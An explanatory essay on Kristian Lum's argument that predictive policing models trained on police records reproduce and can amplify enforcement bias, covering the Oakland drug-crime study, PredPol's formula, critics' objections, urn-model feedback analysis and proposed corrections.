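# Kristian Lum's feedback-loop argument: how biased police data makes predictive systems self-reinforcing

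## What police records measure, and what a model learned from them in Oakland

Predictive policing uses statistical models of past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, or who will be involved, so that a department can send officers in advance. Person-based systems, such as the Chicago Police Department's former "heat list", score individuals. Place-based systems rank small areas of a city, and patrols spend their spare time in the top-ranked areas. PredPol, a commercial product that grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, became the best-known place-based system. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, its customers included more than 60 police departments.

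Kristian Lum, a statistician, began arguing in 2016 that predictive policing software learns where police enforce the law, which may not be where crime happens, and that acting on its forecasts can skew the records further. These claims are separate, because a model can reproduce the bias in its data without making it worse. The bias grows only if police act on the forecasts and what they find goes back into the data. Lum's main evidence, a study of drug crime in Oakland, California, addresses both claims, but its central comparison concerns only the first.

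### How a crime gets into the records

Police records contain only the crimes that police know of and write down, which are far fewer than all the crimes that occur. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between discovered incidents, which are recorded because an officer was there to observe them, and reported incidents, which residents tell the police about, typically by calling 911.

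The mix of calls from the public and discoveries by police depends on the offence. *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), by the anthropologist and PredPol co-founder P. Jeffrey Brantingham, uses burglary as an example. Somebody usually calls the police. If nobody does, an officer may notice a forced door, catch the burglar in the act, or find stolen goods in a car stopped for another reason. Brantingham expects calls to dominate for most property crime and police discovery to dominate for drug use, where no victim has a reason to call, though he adds that precise numbers are hard to find. Much of the later dispute about Oakland depends on this difference.

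Lum worked on records of war deaths before she studied crime records. She spent six years as lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights abuses. According to a profile by the University of Pennsylvania's Warren Center, her work there was mainly on estimating hidden populations, especially unrecorded deaths in violent conflicts. No list of these deaths is complete, because perpetrators conceal killings and families fear retaliation. The group's statisticians therefore compare several incomplete lists and infer the number of missing deaths from the overlap, a method called capture-recapture. In the simplest case, with two independent lists, they multiply the lengths of the lists and divide by the number of names that appear on both. If lists of 100 and 80 names have 40 in common, the estimated total is 200 deaths, and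 it rises to 800 if they have only 10 in common.

Incomplete records would do little harm if every death had the same chance of being recorded, but they can mislead when those chances differ. Lum gave an example in the interview *5 Q's for Kristian Lum* (New, 2017). Suppose 90 percent of a conflict's victims died in its first year, but the recorded deaths are split evenly between the first year and the second. An analyst would conclude that a policy introduced at the start of the second year had no effect, even though killings had fallen sharply. She made a similar point about a project that used machine learning to locate mass graves in Mexico. A model trained on graves already found predicts where people are likely to find graves, so it may miss a region because nobody has searched places like it.

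### Predicting future policing

Lum and William Isaac, then a doctoral student in political science at Michigan State University, applied this reasoning to crime in *To predict and serve?* (2016), an article in the magazine *Significance*. They argued that police databases reflect a mixture of criminality, police strategy and relations between police and residents, and are neither a census of offences nor a random sample of them. A model fitted to such data will forecast the crimes that police will learn about, so "it is predicting future policing, not future crime."

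*Human in the Loop*, Isaac's 2018 dissertation, collects some of the solid research behind each ingredient of the mixture. On strategy, New York's police shifted in the 1990s towards enforcement against minor offences and focused on marijuana in public housing projects in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for public possession rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, but marijuana smoking is unlikely to have risen twentyfold. On community relations, researchers in Milwaukee estimated that minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer 911 calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Isaac also cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 percent increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54 percent increase in the rate at which residents reported household larcenies. This suggests that the number of police affects how often residents call as well as what officers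 see for themselves, which blurs the division between reported and discovered incidents.

Lum repeated the claim to many audiences between 2016 and 2018, in slightly different forms. In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post that accompanied the article, she wrote that the machine learns how police record crime. In the interview with New, she said that predictive policing automates the human bias its buyers hope to remove. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Data Scientist Helping to Create Ethical Robots* (2018), she said that the Oakland work began when she read a predictive policing company's paper and rebuilt its model. She also said that she wanted to challenge the belief that a computer cannot be racist.

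Lum's wording of the second claim, that using the model increases the bias, varied. The summary of her talk at Data & Society, a research institute, says that predictive policing amplifies bias "under some circumstances". The abstract of her conference talk a few months later, *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing* (Lum, 2017), says without that qualifier that the models create a feedback loop. The qualified wording fits the evidence better.

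She did not blame the programming. "The algorithm did exactly what we asked," she said, according to Science News' report from the same conference, *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. She preferred pins on a map because anyone can see what they represent. In her view, an algorithm gives the choice of target unearned authority and leaves nobody accountable for it.

### PredPol's formula

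Lum and Isaac could test PredPol because its developers had published the method. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, adapted a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The software divides a city into square cells, 150 metres on a side, and estimates for each cell n the rate of crime at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

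The first term, μₙ, is a background rate, which is high in cells with many recorded crimes over the past 365 days. The sum runs over every crime i recorded in the cell before time t, and tᵢ is when that crime occurred. Each crime adds a boost that starts at θω and decays exponentially, on the theory that a burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while. ω sets the speed of the decay, and θ is the total number of follow-on crimes the model predicts from a single crime, because the boost adds up to θ over all future time.

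In a simulation, Brantingham set the background rate μₙ at 0.5 crimes a day, θ at 0.6 and ω at 5 per day, values he chose for illustration. One recorded crime then immediately raises the cell's rate from 0.5 to 3.5 crimes a day. The rate falls to about 1.6 after five hours and to 0.52 after a full day. With values like these, the boost is gone by the next day's forecast or soon after, so a long history of heavy enforcement in a neighbourhood would enter the forecast mostly through μₙ.

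Every morning the system re-estimated the parameters, ranked the cells and gave officers the top 20 for each shift. A cell ranked 21st got no directed patrol, however close its score was to the 20th cell's.

The formula's omissions matter most for Lum's argument. It has no term for race, which is why PredPol's founders presented the system as race-neutral, but it also has no term for police presence. Ten recorded crimes raise a cell's forecast by the same amount whether ten crimes took place there or a hundred. Ensign and colleagues note in a footnote that PredPol conflates the amount of crime with the number of recorded incidents.

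The usual test of such a model would not reveal this bias. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy by counting how many of the next shift's reported crimes fell inside the predicted boxes, and they acknowledged that victims under-report all of these offences. If police keep recording crime in the same places, a model that has learned those places will score well. Detecting the bias requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police.

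### The comparison with estimated drug use

No such measure exists for most offences at the neighbourhood level. Victim surveys give national estimates of unreported crime but sample too few people to map crime within a city. Lum and Isaac chose drug offences because health researchers ask people about drug use directly. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, a set of simulated residents that matches the city's census demographics. From these they estimated how many drug users lived in each grid square, and they used this estimate as ground truth, a stand-in for actual crime.

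The estimate of drug use is modelled from a national survey, and *To predict and serve?* concedes that the survey data probably does not describe local drug use perfectly. The paper argues that the survey is still a better guide than police data. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics had treated the survey as more representative than police reports. The survey's designers set out to get a representative sample, whereas arrest data is a by-product of police work. People who hide drug use from a health interviewer also have much stronger reasons to hide it from the police.

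They compared this estimate with the Oakland Police Department's drug records from 2010. Drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two largely non-white and poor areas that had about 200 times as many arrests as areas outside the clusters. Estimated drug use was spread across the whole city, and varied mainly because some squares had more people than others.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. They used a six-month window of past records, according to the study's slides, also titled *To Predict and Serve?* (Isaac and Lum, 2016), which is shorter than the history PredPol used in the field. The algorithm flagged the squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other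 races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. Low-income households would also have experienced a disproportionate share of targeted policing.

The 200-fold gap in arrests compares places, while the twofold racial gap compares groups of people, some of whom live on the same streets. A white household in a flagged part of West Oakland would see the extra patrols too, so the difference in size between the two figures doesn't show that the racial gap is modest.

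This run supports the claim that a model reproduces the bias in its data, and supports it well for drug crime. It cannot show the bias growing, because Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm the real records for 2011 regardless of its forecast the day before, which amounts to assuming that extra patrols find no extra crime. When the article says that the model "reinforces" the bias, it can only mean, for this run, that the forecasts would have sent officers back to the same places. They studied growth in a separate simulation, in which patrols raised recorded crime by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent them.

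### Objections and replies

PredPol did not forecast drug crime, as critics immediately pointed out. According to Motherboard, the company left out both drug offences and arrests. Sean Malinowski, the Los Angeles police officer who worked with the researchers, said it excluded arrests to avoid a "self-fulfilling prophecy". This comes close to conceding Lum's argument for those kinds of data, while denying that it applied to PredPol.

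Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because it was the offence they could check, and that any reasonable model given the same records would have produced much the same forecasts. She also pointed out that officials wanted drug forecasts. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, was running a forecasting contest that included them, and a team led by PredPol's other co-founder, George Mohler, went on to win prizes in it. Isaac later cited emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco's police. Drug crime was therefore a fair choice for the test, and the scenario was plausible. But Lum gave no estimate of the bias in forecasts of burglary or car theft, and it can't be inferred from the 200-fold gap in Oakland.

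Critics also complained that vendors train their systems on crime reports, while the Oakland study used arrests. They were wrong about the Oakland data, which contained all recorded drug incidents, including those that led to no arrest or citation. Lum explained in the HRDAG answers that the article had simplified its language for a general audience. She also argued that switching from arrests to reports would have removed the disparity only if police knew about drug crime equally well in every part of the city yet made arrests only in poor and minority neighbourhoods, which is hard to believe.

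That is persuasive for drug crime, because officers discover most of it, so a report depends on patrols nearly as much as an arrest does. It is a much weaker answer to critics concerned with burglary. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) observed that most place-based systems rely on offences that the public reports, and that if a loop arose there, it would pull patrols towards where residents were calling for help. Burglary reports may be biased, as Lum thinks, but one can still expect them to depend far less on patrols than drug reports do.

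Calls from the public are also an imperfect measure of crime. In WHYY's *Biased Intelligence*, the lawyer Rashida Richardson pointed out that people sometimes call the police about others who are doing nothing illegal. HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, refused to use arrest data and counted a 911 call only after officers had logged it as a serious crime. That step filters out baseless calls, but crimes that nobody reported are still missing from the data. Lum told New that a model trained only on residents' reports would predict where people will ask for police, and that departments would have to decide whether they wanted policing to be a "customer-response service".

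The strongest objection to the Oakland numbers is that the survey-based estimate places drug users at their home addresses, but people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied that most use takes place indoors, in private homes or at parties and clubs, and that roughly 65 percent of the incidents in the Oakland file were for possession. Selling is less likely to happen near the seller's home.

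This answer is only partial, because a home address is a poor guide for about a third of the incidents. Even for possession, police record where they found the drugs, which may be a street corner some distance from the person's home. If Oakland had a few busy street markets, some of the clustering in the records would reflect real drug crime. It would take a great deal of such crime to account for a 200-fold difference, so the direction of the finding is probably right, but its size is not a reliable measure of police bias. Lum also answered that the simulation of growth works whether or not the map of drug use is right. That is true, but it supports only the second claim. The claim that the records misrepresented drug use in Oakland still depends on the map.

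Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who had written a book on police use of data, made a broader criticism in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*. He was responding to a *New York Times* opinion piece that had used the Oakland study to describe the danger to the writer's family. Ferguson wrote that the study was hypothetical, since PredPol used neither drug crimes nor arrests, and Oakland did not use PredPol. He shared the underlying worry and accepted that systems built on crime reports might also worsen over-policing in poor communities of colour. But he argued that imprecise criticism is easy to dismiss, and that Chicago's heat list, which did use arrests, deserved the attention more.

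Isaac and Lum replied in January 2018, in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. They argued that the problem is not limited to one vendor or one offence, because virtually every system depends on police data. They noted that police in Kent, England, had used PredPol for nuisance crimes, where officers have wide discretion over what to record, and that the software had kept suggesting the same locations. Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for the software before its police department backed out. They linked that decision to concerns about minority neighbourhoods that studies such as theirs had substantiated. But their study can't have influenced the decision, because Motherboard reports that the department's head of research withdrew his request for the money in April 2015, a year and a half before the study appeared.

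Ferguson's factual point is correct. No officer in Oakland ever patrolled a square because of these forecasts, and The Markup (2021), which called the study seminal, also noted that it did not involve actual predictions. This was partly because vendors had not released their raw data, so outsiders had few real forecasts to examine. The Kent example is the most useful part of the reply because it applies the argument to offences that PredPol did forecast and that police discretion shapes much as it shapes drug enforcement.

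Isaac and Lum acknowledged that independent comparisons are harder to establish for property crime, which includes the burglaries and car thefts that PredPol forecast in Los Angeles. Without such a comparison, even the direction of the bias is in doubt. Isaac cites an analysis of the national victim survey from 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely than white victims to report crimes. If that holds for burglary, the records understate it in minority neighbourhoods, and a model would send too few patrols there. Brantingham, citing federal figures for 2006 to 2010, says that white victims under-report more than Black or Latino victims do, which would bias the forecasts in the opposite direction. He adds that an officer who is prejudiced against a burglary victim may record the crime as trespassing or vandalism, which removes it from the burglary data and lowers the forecast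 for that street.

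## How a forecast comes to feed on its own results

Lum's second claim is that using a model makes the bias in police records worse. HRDAG describes the process as a "vicious cycle", and *To predict and serve?* sums it up as "selection bias meets confirmation bias". The model forecasts where crime will occur, and the department sends extra patrols there. Officers on those patrols record offences they would otherwise have missed. The model is then retrained on data that includes these new incidents, so its next forecast points to the same places with more apparent support.

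The cycle stops if any step fails. For instance, officers may ignore the forecasts, or their patrols may find only offences that residents would have reported anyway. A department can also exclude patrol findings from the training data, as PredPol said it did with arrests. How much the bias grows therefore depends on how many extra records a patrol produces.

### The 20 percent experiment

In their second Oakland experiment, Lum and Isaac again ran PredPol's algorithm for each day of 2011, but this time they raised the number of observed crimes by 20 percent in every grid square the algorithm flagged. They fed the added crimes into the following days' forecasts. Then they divided the predicted crime rate in flagged squares by the rate in the other squares, and compared this ratio with the one from the unaltered data. The gap between flagged squares and the rest grew wider in the simulation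 than it did with the unaltered data.

Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 percent rather than measuring it. They reasoned in *To predict and serve?* that officers under pressure to be productive might look for more arrests while on patrol, so they would find more crime where they spent more time. The experiment shows what would follow if that were true. Some evidence suggests it is true of minor offences. The economists Chalfin, Hansen, Weisburst and Williams found that larger American police forces make more arrests for low-level "quality-of-life" offences, with a disproportionate effect on Black Americans, but fewer arrests for serious crimes. Their estimates concern whole police forces, so they don't show how much an extra patrol would find in one grid square.

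The increase also did not compound. Lum and Isaac applied it to each day's real incidents, so a square that the algorithm flagged every day would end the year with only 1.2 times its real records. The forecasts could still diverge by more than 20 percent, because PredPol's formula treats a cluster of incidents as a sign of more to come. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported that the algorithm became "orders of magnitude" more confident in its predictions, but the text of Lum and Isaac's article gives no such figure.

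A higher forecast does not always bring more patrols, either. Brantingham pointed out that a place always on the list of targets cannot be flagged more often, no matter how many crimes officers add to its record. Extra records matter most near the cut-off, where a few can move a cell from 21st place to 20th. The experiment measured the gap in predicted rates, and patrols may have become less concentrated than that gap suggests.

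Lum made a stronger claim in HRDAG's answers to critics. She wrote that applying the algorithm would make a department's data unrepresentative even if the data were representative at the start. Whether that happens depends on how the department uses forecasts to assign patrols.

### When a bias persists, grows or fades

In an invented example, two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a day. The department starts by sending 60 percent of its patrols to North and 40 percent to South, for no good reason. Officers discover offences in proportion to their presence, so they find 60 in North and 40 in South. The model retrains every night on that day's records alone.

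If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the records, the split stays at 60:40 indefinitely, so the bias persists but does not grow. A department that began with a representative split of 50:50 would also stay there.

If the department sends every patrol to the district with more records, the split becomes 100:0 on the second day. Officers then find 100 offences in North and none in South, and they never return to South. Representative data would not prevent this, because as soon as one district led by a single recorded offence, it would get all the patrols.

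Reports from residents can undo the bias. Suppose residents of each district report 20 offences a day that no officer discovered, and patrols again follow the records. On the first day North has 80 records and South has 60, which gives North 57.1 percent of the next day's patrols. Its share falls to 55.1 percent the day after and to about 51 percent within a week. This works because the number of reports does not depend on where the patrols are. The reports would not help if the department sent every patrol to the leading district, because North would then have 120 records and South only 20.

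Residents' reports restore an even split of patrols only if people in both districts are equally likely to report crime. If residents report 20 offences a day in North and 10 in South, North's share of the patrols rises from 60 percent towards 67 percent, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

### The urn model

This example involves no chance, and the model keeps no data for more than a day. Ensign and colleagues, who used Lum and Isaac's data and their implementation of PredPol, studied a version that involves chance and keeps data for longer. They represented the records as coloured balls in an urn, a device mathematicians understand well. They relied on a theorem that Renlund proved in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010). That paper traces the basic urn to Eggenberger and Pólya, who proposed it in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease.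 The urn starts with one white and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. After one white draw, the chance of drawing white rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the first few draws have a large influence on the rest.

In the policing version, a single officer covers districts A and B. Each ball in the urn stands for a recorded incident, red for A and black for B. A draw decides where the officer goes each day, so the chance of a visit equals the district's share of the records. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains a ball of that district's colour. Ensign and colleagues assumed the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both districts, which rules out prejudice in what the officer notices or writes down. They counted an allocation as correct if each district's share of patrols equals its share of crime.

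When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a Beta distribution. If the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, the probability density of ending at share x is proportional to

xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share of either colour is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If it starts with many balls, the final share is usually close to the starting share. The two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If they had the same amount of crime, the officer would still end up spending about 62 percent of the time in the first, and the result would fall between 59 and 65 percent in 95 of 100 trials. The starting bias persists on average, so the officer would not learn that the districts are alike, however long the patrols continued. An officer who chose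 a district each day by tossing a fair coin would learn that the two have equal crime.

Unequal rates produce a runaway feedback loop that moves patrols further and further from the correct split. If the officer meets a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, then B should get 52.4 percent of the visits, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run it gets 100 percent.

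As long as both districts have balls in the urn, B's share of the new balls is larger than its share of the balls already there. When the urn is evenly divided, the officer visits both districts equally often, and B supplies 11 of every 21 new balls, or 52.4 percent. These raise B's share of the urn, which brings it more visits. By the time B has 60 percent of the balls, it supplies 62.3 percent of the new ones. By Renlund's theorem, the urn can settle only at a split where the average change in B's share is zero and where small departures correct themselves. Here the average change is zero only when one district has all the balls, and that split is stable only when the district is B.

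B eventually dominates even if the records initially favour A, so the loop in this model exaggerates a real difference in crime. Lum and Isaac were worried instead about a loop that entrenches a false difference left over from past enforcement. The urn with equal rates preserves such a difference but doesn't increase it.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long the process takes. The basic urn keeps every record, so each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. In a rough calculation with rates of 10 and 11 percent and an even start, B would reach a 90 percent share only after tens of billions of recorded incidents. If one district had 10 percent more crime, a model retrained on only the last day's records would reach that share in just over three weeks. A runaway loop is therefore a practical concern mainly for systems that discard old records.

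PredPol used a limited window of past records, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They then simulated the two Oakland districts 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. When the simulations used only discovered incidents, they converged on sending all patrols to the first district, although its correct share was 56.7 percent.

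### Adding residents' reports

Most police data also contains reported incidents, which reach the records wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues gave discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported incidents a weight w_r, with the two weights adding up to 1. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the crime rates and s is the first district's share of the patrols, the first district gains λ₁(w_r + w_d·s) in weighted records on an average day. The second gains λ₂(w_r + w_d(1 − s)). The urn settles where the new records have the same split as the old ones:

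s = λ₁(w_r + w_d·s) / [λ₁(w_r + w_d·s) + λ₂(w_r + w_d(1 − s))]

With the Oakland rates and equal weights, the solution gives the first district 59.9 percent of patrols. At that split, the first district gains 2.950 weighted records a day and the second gains 1.976, so the first district's share of new weighted records is also 59.9 percent. Reports remove most of the error, but the first district's share of patrols is still about three percentage points too high.

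The table gives the solutions for other weights. It also includes Ensign and colleagues' second comparison, between the first district and a randomly chosen one with an estimated 2.36 incidents a day.

| Weight on discovered incidents | First district's share, against the second | First district's share, against the random one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 61.6% |
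| 0.5 | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

These figures bear on the dispute over whether a study of drug crime is relevant to burglary. If residents report most burglaries, burglary data belongs near the top of the table, where feedback adds almost nothing. Drug offences belong near the bottom. Even in the middle row, discoveries make up only about a third of the new records and reports make up the rest, because residents call from both districts every day while the officer visits only one.

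The error also shrinks when the two districts have similar crime rates. Ensign and colleagues observe that this does little to help a police department, since forecasts are useful only where crime rates differ.

Their result for reports also makes the generous assumption that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) dropped this assumption in a simulation of two districts, described in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). If crime was nearly even but residents of one district were more than twice as likely to report it, the district with less crime could end up with most of the patrols. Patrols also went to the wrong district when nobody reported anything and officers could see offences more easily in the district with less crime.

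### Sending patrols only to the top-ranked areas

In the urn model, the officer visits districts in proportion to their recorded crime, but PredPol flagged only the highest-ranked cells, which is closer to sending every officer to the leading district. FRA simulated this practice with an earthquake-style model and 25 neighbourhoods that all had the same true crime rate, five of which started with higher recorded crime. After a simulated year, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the others. In another run, the starting records matched true crime exactly, and the model still came to overestimate crime in the leading neighbourhoods.

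This supports Lum's claim that representative data can become unrepresentative. But FRA assumed, without measuring it, that a police visit makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime, a far stronger effect than the 20 percent Lum and Isaac assumed.

In *A data-driven analysis of the interplay between criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Ugwudike and colleagues (2022) found that predictive policing algorithms create biased feedback loops even from completely random data. They concluded that the choice of model can cause the bias by itself. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) doubt that conclusion because the simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked areas. Ten areas would therefore have received all the attention even if the model had scored every area the same. When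 Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback and kept the model, no hot spots formed. The doubt seems justified, because sending all patrols to the top-ranked area can produce a runaway loop even when the model is only a count.

However, the choice of model can matter when patrols are not confined to the top areas. In FRA's simulation of two districts with equal crime, no reports and a starting split of 20:80, the split did not change when patrols simply followed the records. When FRA used a basic machine learning method called naive Bayes instead, the second district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. Naive Bayes also produced a runaway loop from an even start, by amplifying random differences in the data. It sent all patrols to one district in five of the ten runs and to the other district in the rest. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

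Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol's own algorithm. They retrained it daily on the previous 180 days of incidents, chose between two districts in proportion to its predicted rates, and repeated the simulated year 300 times. The predictions fluctuated widely from run to run and did not settle at the true crime rates. Adding many reported incidents did not solve the problem. The urn model explains why a loop can form, but these results suggest that it is a poor guide to how a loop would develop in a particular city. Renlund makes a similar point about urn models of disease and learning, which he says are mainly of qualitative interest.

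### If patrols prevent crime

The urn model has only two districts and records only the number of incidents. Ensign and colleagues expect the same feedback with more districts, and they acknowledge that different types of crime could interact in ways they did not study. A more serious omission is that patrols in the model never prevent crime, although prevention is the main reason for sending them. If patrols prevented more offences than they discovered, recorded crime would fall wherever police went, and the next forecast would send them elsewhere, so the loop would correct itself.

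Some evidence suggests that ordinary patrols prevent little crime. *Police Patrols and Crime* used GPS data from officers' devices to study an increase in police presence across more than 6,000 small areas. It found no statistically detectable relation between patrols and crime, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out fairly small effects. By contrast, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues estimated that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides.

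The GPS result makes it reasonable to leave deterrence out of a simple model, but it may also weaken the assumption that patrols find more crime. Such studies usually measure crime through police records, which would have risen if the extra patrols had uncovered many unreported offences. The balance between prevention and discovery probably differs by offence. An officer looking for drugs can easily find offences to record, while officers discover so few burglaries that even a small deterrent effect could outweigh those discoveries.

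## Correcting the loop, and the same problem in lending, hiring and other systems

In the urn model, a district that gets more patrols also gets more records, even if it has no more crime than other districts. A department that knows how it divided its patrols can adjust for this. Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the incidents that officers discover before retraining the model. With two districts, the chance of discarding an incident equals the share of patrols sent to the district where officers found it.

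Suppose two districts have equal crime, but officers spend 90 percent of their days in the first and 10 percent in the second. If they find a crime on one day in ten, 1,000 days of patrols will produce about 90 incidents in the first district and 10 in the second. The department then discards 90 percent of the incidents from the first district and 10 percent of those from the second. About nine remain from each, so the model predicts equal crime in both.

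The method also works when crime rates differ. If the first district has crime rate λ₁ and gets a share p of the patrols, officers find incidents there at an average rate of pλ₁, and the department keeps a fraction 1 − p of them. In the second district, officers find incidents at an average rate of (1 − p)λ₂, and the department keeps a fraction p. The department therefore keeps incidents at average rates of p(1 − p)λ₁ and p(1 − p)λ₂, which are in the ratio λ₁ : λ₂ for any p between 0 and 1.

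Survey statisticians solve the same problem with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, which divides each observation by its chance of entering the sample. In the example, dividing 90 incidents by 0.9 and 10 incidents by 0.1 gives 100 for each district. Ensign and colleagues describe their rule as a variant of this method. Weighting uses all 100 observed incidents, whereas discarding leaves 18, but weighting counts a single chance discovery in the neglected district as ten incidents.

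Weighting also works for any number of districts, while the discard rule, taken literally, can fail with three. If three districts have crime in the ratio 3:2:1, they should get 50, 33 and 17 percent of the patrols, but the rule would eventually give them 60, 40 and 0. Ensign and colleagues analysed only two districts. They expected their solution to generalise, though they warned of technical difficulties with the smaller probabilities involved.

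### Testing the correction on PredPol

The correction changes only the data that goes into a model, so a department could use it with software whose code is secret. Ensign and colleagues added it to their simulation of PredPol's algorithm in Oakland. The forecasts had previously failed to settle at the true crime rates, but with the correction they fluctuated around the correct split between districts. Individual runs were still noisy.

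When the data included residents' reports, Ensign and colleagues limited the discarding to discovered incidents. They also gave extra weight to reports from the district without a patrol, to make up for incidents that officers would have discovered there. The corrected forecasts again appeared to converge on the right shares.

In the simulation, every district had some chance of being patrolled each day. If a department patrols only the 20 top-ranked cells, its patrols can't discover any crime in the others, and no weight can make up for the missing observations. The department would have to send some patrols to low-ranked areas, preferably at random, before it could correct its data.

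The correction also assumes that officers on patrol discover crime at its true rate. If two districts have equal crime but officers record twice as many incidents per visit in one of them, the corrected data will show twice as much crime there. Discarding records in proportion to patrols can't remove this error, because it doesn't come from the number of patrols. Residents' reports cause the same problem if people in one district call the police more readily. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that their solution might not work under these conditions.

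The correction therefore addresses Lum's second claim, that using a model makes the bias grow, but only part of her first. Old enforcement patterns lose influence as corrected records accumulate, but bias in what officers notice and record today stays in the data.

### Learning only from the people selected

Police learn little about crime in places they do not patrol, and banks and employers have a similar problem. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. In *Decision making with limited feedback*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in policing and parole. They cited Lum and Isaac's Oakland study as evidence that limited feedback could lead police back to the same neighbourhoods.

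They showed that parole decisions are mathematically equivalent to a known puzzle called apple tasting. A grower can find out whether an apple is good only by biting it, which makes it unsellable, and a parole board can find out whether a prisoner would reoffend only by releasing them. If a model wrongly labels a type of prisoner as dangerous, the board keeps them all in prison and never sees evidence that the model was wrong.

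The solution is for the board to release some prisoners at random even when the model predicts a crime. If there are T cases and the model would make M wrongful refusals even if it learned from each one, the best probability of an override is roughly √(M/T). With more overrides, the board releases more people who reoffend, and with fewer, it takes longer to notice each wrongful refusal. Together these effects add at most about 2√(TM) mistakes. For 10,000 cases and M = 25, the board would override about 5 percent of refusals, which would add up to 1,000 mistakes.

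Ensign and colleagues recognised that releasing prisoners at random might not be tenable. Researchers instead rely on the random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency. This works well only if the average chance of release is near one half for every type of case, which is unlikely for people convicted of murder.

For policing, the second paper changed the goal from learning crime rates to minimising uncaught crime. Suppose three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and a department sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers, each of whom can catch one crime. Five crimes go uncaught and two officers are idle. Sending all four officers to the third district would leave three crimes uncaught and no officers idle. Both numbers fall by two, because uncaught crimes minus idle officers always equals total crimes minus total officers. A department can therefore compare patrol plans by counting idle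 officers, without knowing how many crimes it missed. This again assumes that officers detect whatever crime is there.

Researchers still study the problem under the name "censored feedback". *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) cites the urn paper, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites both papers by Ensign and colleagues.

Lum's first claim also applies to parole and bail, because reoffending is usually measured by re-arrest, which depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. In *The Impact of Overbooking on a Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), Lum, Boudin and Price studied a related problem in San Francisco's pilot of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people awaiting trial. Charges that prosecutors later dropped, or that ended in acquittal, had raised the recommended level of supervision in about 27 percent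 of cases, so the police's initial choice of charges affected the scores even when no conviction followed. The study measured bias in the tool's inputs but did not test whether the tool's recommendations led to further arrests.

### Fair lending and shrinking groups of users

In Lum's loop, the records can change while the crime rate stays the same, but lending decisions can also change the borrowers themselves. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* whether rules meant to help a disadvantaged group improve its average credit score. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default, so a loan can hurt the person who gets it.

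Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. It will lend only to people with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default subtracts 150, a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above 67 percent. A rule that lowered the bank's cutoff to 70 percent for the disadvantaged group would raise the additional borrowers' scores on average. If the cutoff were 50 percent, borrowers at the cutoff would lose an average of 37.5 points.

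Liu and colleagues proved that two common fairness rules can improve a disadvantaged group's position, leave it unchanged or worsen it. One rule requires equal lending rates across groups, and the other requires equal lending rates among people who would repay. Under a mild assumption, a bank that maximises profit never worsens the group's position, though it may refuse many people who would have benefited. But if biased data leads the bank to underestimate the group's ability to repay, the fairness rules cause harm in fewer situations, which strengthens the case for them.

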